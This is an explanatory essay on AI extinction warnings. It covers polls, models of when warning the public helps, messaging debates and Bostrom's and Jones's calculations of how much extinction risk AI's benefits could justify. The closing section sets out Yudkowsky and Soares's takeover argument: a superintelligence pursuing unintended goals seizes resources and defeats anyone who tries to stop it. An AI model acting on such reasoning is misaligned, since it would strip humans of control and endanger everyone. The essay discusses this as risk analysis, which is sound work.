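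Recent grants make a sudden collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms very unlikely. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which roughly quadrupled the yearly amount. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long. A few large grants can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the foundations may have decided on some of the money before the warnings.

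The new money for AI safety comes largely from Coefficient Giving. If it displaces anything, it is more likely to displace funding for that funder's other causes, such as global health and farmed animals, than funding for research on biased algorithms.

### When other problems crowd out extinction

Conversely, people who fear extinction sometimes worry that the public is too busy with other problems to care. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and why. Of the 342 who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. About 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason.

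The 36% is a share of those who disagreed. Only about one in nine of all participants rejected the statement because of other priorities. In an earlier and larger survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Other problems therefore seem to keep some people, but not most, from being concerned about extinction.

The wording probably inflated the figure. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison; one wrote "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want governments to regulate it. But people's stated reasons can be rationalisations, as Rethink Priorities points out, so dropping the comparison might not change their minds.

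Among people who disagreed, 43% of the younger ones mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older ones. This difference was found by chance in a small sample, but if it holds up, warnings that present extinction as a rival to climate change could put off young people who might otherwise be sympathetic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not led to sustained public mobilisation in any case.

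### Rising together or competing for time

The experiments suggest that worries about AI tend to rise together, or at least don't displace each other. This makes sense, because a person who learns that developers can't fully control their systems has reason to worry about both takeover and biased decisions. Some remedies also apply to both. For example, Connecticut's new protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose either kind of danger.

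Legislators have limited time, but extinction warnings reduce the time they spend on AI's present harms only if extinction takes up more hours than the warnings add. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If warnings raise the total to 200 hours and 80 of those go to extinction, present harms get 120, more than before. If the warnings raise the total to only 150 and extinction still takes 80, present harms get 70.

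The surge of interest in 2023 seems to fit the first case, since members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The second case becomes more likely once AI fills the agenda, or when the two goals need different measures. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may greatly improve fairness without helping to prevent a takeover. A regulator with ten engineers would have to choose which of the two goals they work on.

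In either case, the extra hours must be taken from something else, possibly from subjects unrelated to AI. A campaigner against biased algorithms can benefit when AI becomes a bigger political issue, but a campaigner for malaria control usually can't. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but their published test covers only the harms of AI. The clearest case of displacement so far is outside politics, where 80,000 Hours decided to advertise fewer jobs in other causes. It did so deliberately, so whether this counts as a distraction depends on whether it is right to put AI first.

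## Whether to warn the public, and in what terms

Warnings about extinction can do damage even if they take no attention away from other harms. A scientist who thinks AI could kill everyone has to weigh that damage against any useful action people might take in response.

| | AI will kill everyone unless people act | AI will not kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | People have time to prepare. But the warning may spread fear, split the public along party lines, provoke violence, or start a race by advertising AI's power | The same fear, division and violence, plus lost credibility after a false alarm |
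| Stay quiet | Society loses time to prepare | No cost, unless people later learn that the speaker hid a real fear |

### When silence is the better choice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of well-known scientists is deciding whether to warn the public. If AI is going to kill everyone, the warning has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing it, which saves 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive in expectation. The fear and violence it causes are as bad as 500 deaths, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger isn't real, people trust scientists less and some ignore later warnings about pandemics, which costs 10,000 lives. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone when nobody warns, the warning does more good than harm when

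p × 800,000 > 500 + (1 − p) × 10,000

This holds when p is above about 1.3%. Based on these numbers, Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, should speak out, while a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38% should not.

| Change to the example | Silence is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Fear and violence cost twice as much | 1.4% |
| Lost credibility costs twice as much | 2.5% |
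| The warning is a tenth as likely to prevent extinction | 12% |

Lost credibility largely determines the answer because it makes up about 95% of the total downside of warning at the threshold. It is also very hard to estimate. Someone who warns of a 10% risk of extinction will look wrong nine times out of ten even if the estimate is right, and in the remaining case nobody will survive to see that the warning was justified. If the warning leads people to prevent the disaster, it will also look like a false alarm. Scientists can limit the loss of credibility by giving a probability and a date instead of simply predicting doom.

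Unlike the other drawbacks of a warning, a race among developers would reduce the warning's benefit. If advertising AI's power makes developers hurry, safety researchers have less time. If that cancels nine tenths of the benefit, the threshold for warning rises to a 12% risk of extinction, and if it cancels all of it, no level of risk justifies the warning. So someone who thinks extinction is very likely should worry much more about starting a race than about looking foolish.

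People who fear AI can help to build it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did when he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. But in 2026 the largest companies and governments already treat AI as a strategic priority, so one more warning would probably do little to speed up the race to build it.

### What people are owed

Another argument for warning doesn't depend on whether the warning works:

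1. People have a right to know about a serious risk of death that others impose on them, so that they can object or protect themselves.
2. AI companies impose such a risk on everyone.
3. So people who know about the risk, above all those who create it, owe the public the truth about it.

Doctors don't list every one-in-a-million side effect, so the first premise needs some threshold for what counts as serious. Sceptics reject the second premise. But if experts disagree about whether the risk is serious, the public can still be owed an honest account of the disagreement.

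The argument is also stronger against deception than against silence. A company researcher who puts the risk at 10% and tells reporters that the technology is safe is deceiving them. A malaria doctor who privately shares that estimate but never mentions it is only withholding an opinion, which is much easier to excuse. Even the superforecaster who has good reason not to start a campaign should give the 0.38% estimate when asked.

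Voters seem to want a say. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, but only 8% disagreed.

### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sees no conflict between honesty and effectiveness here. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that if a speaker treats the fear of extinction as embarrassing, listeners will too. He describes a dinner where the boldest warning the other guests gave an elected official was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence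 wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares also thinks that mild messages arouse suspicion. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that an even milder version might have survived, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, because people who expected everyone to die would have asked for more than annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

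His better evidence is the response to the book before it came out in 2025. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book in private had endorsed it publicly, and even public praise is much easier than voting for a law.

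Plain speaking can backfire if the speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners who find it surprising may feel insulted and stop listening. Soares partly accepts this. He acknowledges that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash, and he uses "courage" to refer to the content of what people say.

### The case for nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend almost the opposite. They want the public to demand rules that would reduce all AI risks, including extinction, but they would start by talking about jobs and children. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war, but they point out that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that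 many viewers remembered the Second World War.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

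Messages about jobs did best, although people in focus groups rarely connected their worry about their own jobs with politics. Messages about children came second. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

The test has several weaknesses. Its authors are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The method only compares messages with each other, so the message that came last might still move many people. Nobody had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, and the mental health theme scored badly largely because of one of them.

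The ranking may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. That supports their case for emphasizing concrete harms. But the extinction warnings of September 2026 prompted lawmakers to call for new rules, the kind of effect such warnings had supposedly failed to produce.

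Even if messages about jobs move people more, they may build support for the wrong policies. A voter who fears unemployment may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would make an AI takeover less likely.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some support to Soares, who wrote it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk to about 180 people. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

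That overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

| Knowledge of the topic beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
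| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, and the only two self-described experts who changed theirs became less worried. Two people are too few to show a trend, but the experts may have already known the arguments, or they may have seen weaknesses that newcomers missed.

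The audience had chosen to come, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, but there was no control group, and people who had just heard a persuasive speaker may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted or led them to act.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence that warnings change beliefs, because they assigned headlines at random. Extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. It is less clear whether such a change affects what people want governments to do. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that Americans who saw more risk in AI in 2023 were more likely to support slowing it or banning some systems.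 But this is a correlation, and some people may give both answers because they dislike AI.

### What the public already believes

Most Americans already think AI might be dangerous, so they don't need to be told that. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found later that month that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

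The wording makes a large difference. In 2026, YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Only 41% were, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

Support for stopping AI depends even more on the alternative:

| Poll | Choice offered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
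| Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September | A pause, or continued development for its benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stopping until someone can evaluate safety, or one of three other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Many people who would choose a ban over doing nothing prefer a slowdown when that is an option. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. Campaigners can therefore find a majority for or against a ban, depending on how they ask.

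The warnings of September 2026 don't seem to have changed general attitudes much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% of adults in February thought AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% for October. These two polls gave respondents different answer options, which could hide a small change, but a large one is unlikely.

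Belief in the risk also has little effect on daily life. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. If most people already believe the warning and carry on as before, repeating it may do less good than telling them what they could ask their representatives to do.

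### When the warning comes from a company

Some people suspect that AI company leaders' warnings are marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Another suspicion is that the leaders are seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting safety tests that only large companies can afford.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in these leaders, and in May 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain more power for themselves.

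One reply is that a self-interested speaker can still be right, and many people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. A company that warns of extinction also invites regulation and frightens customers. The suspicion should therefore make listeners discount the warning without ignoring it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive privately considers the risk serious. If executives who do would warn 80% of the time, and executives who don't would warn 40% of the time for commercial reasons, hearing the warning raises the 30% to about 46%. An employee who resigns over the danger gives up a salary, so perhaps only 5% of employees without a serious fear would do the same. With the other figures unchanged, the resignation raises the 30% to about 87%. (Either person could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.)

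Distrust of a company may even help those who want regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. A listener who dismisses an executive's warning as a sales pitch may still want the government to regulate the executive's company.

### Anxiety, fatalism and party politics

Anxiety could do more harm than violence because it affects so many more people. If a warning lowered the quality of life of 100 million people by 1% for a year, the loss would equal a million years of life, or 20,000 lives of 50 years each. Replacing the 500 deaths in the example with this figure raises the threshold for warning from 1.3% to about 3.7%. Polls give only a rough idea of the effect. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but neither word implies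 serious anxiety.

Fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done, would defeat the purpose of a warning, and there are some signs of it. In the May CBS News poll, 67% thought US government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure that people use AI appropriately. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, a majority believed that someone will develop superhuman AI. But just under two thirds of those surveyed still supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe, so people can apparently expect an effort to fail and still support it.

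The partisan divide over AI has clearly changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Confidence in AI has shifted in a similar way. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the two parties' figures had almost exactly reversed.

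Warnings may not be responsible for this. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans may be following him. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI in October 2025. But it asked about many kinds of harm, so concern about extinction could have become partisan even if concern about AI in general had not.

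Democrats and Republicans still agree much more about policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People who warn the public are therefore less likely to deepen the divide if they ask for something both parties support than if they attack the president.

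### Violence

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto advocating killing AI executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest.

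These cases don't show that extinction warnings cause violence. Ellis and colleagues link the threats to growing opposition to AI in general, which has many causes. One man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic staff described the threat as punishment for a supposed theft. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about the suspect's mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July. These could matter more than anything he had read.

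A warning that reaches 100 million people could get someone killed if it moves just one of them to violence. Speakers can easily lower that risk by condemning violence, directing anger at laws instead of named executives, and offering a lawful way to act. A few attacks would hardly change the threshold in the example, because their direct harm is small compared with the possible loss of eight billion lives, but they could discredit everyone who gives the same warning peacefully.

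### Where persuasion and accuracy conflict

A message can persuade people without being accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that news of one suicide linked to a chatbot leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, and they value these stories "regardless of how common they may be". Using the stories this way may win support, but the campaigner would knowingly be relying on the audience's mistake.

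If a campaigner fears extinction but talks only about children's safety, listeners will misunderstand why the campaigner wants new laws and what those laws need to do, even if every sentence is true. Listeners who later find out may feel tricked, and Soares thinks mild messages create this suspicion. The campaigner can avoid this by mentioning both concerns. Someone who cares mainly about children's safety needn't mention extinction.

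The opposite temptation is to exaggerate the risk. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction can honestly say "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." Someone who puts the risk at 10% and says the same thing overstates their own estimate tenfold, and may lead listeners to accept sacrifices up to ten times as large as that estimate can justify. Saying that Nobel laureates fear extinction is accurate, but it misrepresents expert opinion if the speaker leaves out the scientists who think the risk is tiny.

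Accurate warnings will sometimes make people less afraid. The 17% of Americans who think AI is almost certain to be able to destroy humanity are far more worried than most experts, whose median estimates of the risk are in single digits. A campaigner who wants support for a pause has little reason to correct this belief, but an honest account of the evidence would correct it.

The two don't always conflict. Hubinger's warning in September gave both a probability and a time frame, and SmarterArticles notes that CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* all covered it.

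## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

A government that believes the warnings still has to weigh the risk of extinction against the cures, longer lives and wealth that AI might bring. The trade-off is easiest to see when the only options are to build superintelligence now or never build it.

### Russian roulette or surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine improves enormously, which superintelligence might make possible.

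His simplest model counts only people now alive. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that it stops ageing, so that everyone has the same annual risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises average remaining life when

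(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. For example, with a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately, people can still expect 140 more years on average, over three times what they have now.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the annual risk after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, m₁/m₀ is 40/1,400. Doubling the quality of life only raises the limit from 97% to about 99%, because it was already close to 100%.

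The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence helps less. If it does not affect ageing but extends people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also becomes twice as good, the limit rises to two thirds.

The acceptable risk of extinction also varies between people. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years could accept a risk of up to 71%, but a 20-year-old who expects 60 more could accept only 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

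These limits are on the risk that everyone dies, so they don't apply directly to estimates of AI takeover. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case the tolerable risk of misalignment would be even higher. That is true only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a launch leads to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the hoped-for life is good. The limit on extinction risk then drops from 97% to 77%, because each percentage point of misery risk is as bad as two points of extinction risk.

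### What the extra years are worth

The 97% limit assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Most people probably don't value extra years that way. As Bostrom notes, few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

A standard way to allow for this is to make the value of L remaining years proportional to L^(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is zero if every year counts equally and higher if extra years lose value faster. The condition becomes

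x < 1 − (40/L)^(1 − γ)

The table's second column gives the number of years that someone with 40 years left would need to be offered to accept an even chance of immediate death. Readers can use it to find roughly which row fits their own preferences.

| γ | Years needed to accept a coin toss with death | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings 1,400 years | If it brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 97% | 33% |
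| 0.26 | 102 | 93% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 83% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1,280 | 51% | 8% |

Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics, where most estimates are between 0.15 and 0.35. Those estimates come from choices about lives of ordinary length, so using 0.26 for a choice between 40 and 1,400 years of life is a large extrapolation.

The formula also assumes that extra years never stop adding value. Someone who thinks that about 70 years make a full life would gain little from living to 1,400, whatever γ is. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients evidently wanted to go on living even in poor health, but that is only weak evidence that people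 would want to live for another thousand years.

Discounting the future matters more than a γ of 0.26. Suppose each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, so that a year a century from now counts for about a twentieth of this year. With γ at zero, the limit is then 44% if superintelligence brings 1,400 years and 15% if it brings 60. Most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they hardly count, while the years that people could lose are close. (If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit for 1,400 years goes back up to 72%.)

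The weakest premise is that superintelligence would lengthen everyone's life so much. Stopping ageing may be harder than it looks, and whoever controls the treatment may not give it to everyone. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and people otherwise live another 40. Survivors can then expect 176 years on average, so a person who counts every year equally should accept an extinction risk of up to 77%. If the chance of 1,400 years is only 1%, the limit is still 25%. Accepting a one in four risk that everyone dies for a 1% chance of a very long life looks a lot like a Pascal's mugging. With γ at 0.8, the two limits fall to 9% and 1%.

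People might also get longer lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research has a 50% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, they can already expect 720 years on average, and the limit falls from 97% to 49%. A 50% chance seems optimistic, given how slow progress on ageing has been. But weaker AI systems could help with the research, so the probability shouldn't be zero.

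### Growth against extinction

Most economic arguments for AI are about income rather than lifespan. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) examines how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth.

In the first version of his model, society runs an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant annual risk of extinction. It can switch the AI off for good at any time, after which consumption stays where it is. Another year of running the AI is worth it as long as

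annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. If running the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the expected loss is therefore equal to 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain the AI brings, so society should run it. At a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12% and exceeds the gain, so society should never switch it on.

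As people get richer, they become willing to pay more years' worth of consumption for a year of life, so the cost of the risk rises. At an annual risk of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way.
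- With a curvature of 2, satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift it above. Society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.
- With a curvature of 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

(The curvature here applies to consumption, while Bostrom's γ applies to years of life, so 2 and 0.26 are not rival estimates of the same thing.)

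Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI does, which overstates the case for running the AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. With almost logarithmic utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In one other case, society should no longer run the AI at all. The effect is smaller when AI growth is very fast, because 2% a year then adds little to what people already have.

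In the second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI permanently and faces the whole risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that Jones includes to see whether any amount of wealth could justify a large risk. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks of extinction that society should accept:

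| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because satisfaction from wealth has a ceiling and people who are already well off are not far below it. The model puts no such ceiling on the benefit of longer lives, so a second century of life adds another hundred years of satisfaction.

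A short calculation explains most of the jump. Jones discounts the future by an effective 1% a year. Adding the 1% death rate gives 2%, so the years ahead are equivalent to 1/0.02, or 50, years at full value. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and raises the equivalent to about 67 years. Exchanging 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile up to an extinction risk of 25%, and the extra consumption raises that limit by a few percentage points.

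For someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10%, the medical benefits can therefore determine whether to go ahead. With a curvature of 2, a 10% risk is above the acceptable limit if AI brings only growth, even infinite growth, but well below it if AI also doubles life expectancy. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should go ahead in every case in the table.

The choice of utility function matters as much as any fact about AI. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses more curved functions. Those functions imply that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more and they start from a lower level.

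In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too.

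The 91% figure assumes that a society that turns AI down never builds it later, and so gives up longer lives for all time. If it could build a safe system a century later, future generations would lose only one century of the benefits. That is why Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed if future people count.

### Killing some people to save others

Killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest would pass the same test as Bostrom's gamble. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life ahead of them in total, compared with 320 billion for all eight billion people today. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would approve of such a plan, so either the calculation leaves out something important or the two cases differ morally.

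He has replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. A second reply is that some people object to very unequal outcomes, and in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. Both replies have some force, but the first applies less well to the companies that would build the system, since they would be doing more than allowing it.

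The gamble is worse than the massacre in one respect. After the massacre, the 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, but after a failed gamble nobody could. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his model, which treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and he says this could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk.

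The effect of counting future people is easy to add to Bostrom's sum. Let F be the years of future people's lives that extinction would prevent, divided by the number of people now alive. If those future people would live equally long whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, the condition becomes

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

If only about 25 billion more people are ever born, as in the gloomy projection, F is about 234 years and the limit is still 83%. If there are ten trillion future people who each live for 80 years, F is 100,000 years and the limit is 1.3%. Counting a few more generations therefore hardly changes the limit, but counting a very long future rules out almost any risk. The 1.3% limit would be too low if humanity would probably die out anyway without superintelligence, and Bostrom does expect aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

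### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes the lack of consent one of his main criticisms of Bostrom's paper, which doesn't discuss it. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want to take the risk of developing AI. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

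Defenders of the gamble can reply that a ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including terminally ill people who would accept a high risk for the chance of a cure. But most moral traditions treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, so the gamble needs consent more than a ban does. The limited evidence, such as the AI Policy Institute's June poll, suggests that most American voters would refuse consent until companies can show that they control the technology.

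Häggström also thinks Bostrom's calculation misrepresents people's preferences. It counts how long and how well people live, but many people also care about what happens after their death, such as whether their grandchildren have children and whether humanity continues. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but only for living ones. An old person might want a delay for a grandchild's sake, while a young person might want superintelligence sooner for a grandparent's, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. A person can therefore reject the gamble because of what living people want, without believing anyone has a duty to create future generations.

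Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, the reason may be that people haven't thought about how much they would gain, or that they don't believe the offer.

Bostrom's defence is that the 97% figure is only the threshold below which a launch raises life expectancy under his stated assumptions, not a claim about what risk is acceptable overall. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In his richer models, where safety work lowers the risk over time, a short delay is often better than an immediate launch. Häggström calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause" and worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally. The criticism is partly fair, because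 Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", and a reader who remembers only that phrase will draw a stronger conclusion than the model supports.

### From acceleration to a ban

Accelerationists, who want AI progress to go faster, argue mainly from the deaths that AI could prevent. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. So if superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it 16 months earlier would be worth an extra 1% risk of extinction, at least to someone who counts only deaths among people now alive.

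AI would prevent few deaths that soon, however, because new treatments spread slowly. If a cure for ageing took a decade to reach most of the world, more than 600 million people would die in the meantime at the present rate. The argument is a stronger reason not to give up AI permanently than to accept more risk to get it a year earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the other end of the scale. Bostrom describes them as regarding superintelligence as "an almost certain doom". They want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

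1. Developers using anything like today's methods can't reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.
2. Almost any other goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and without people who might interfere.
3. A superintelligence would be able to take those resources and defeat anyone who tried to stop it.
4. So if anyone builds one with such methods, everyone will almost certainly die.

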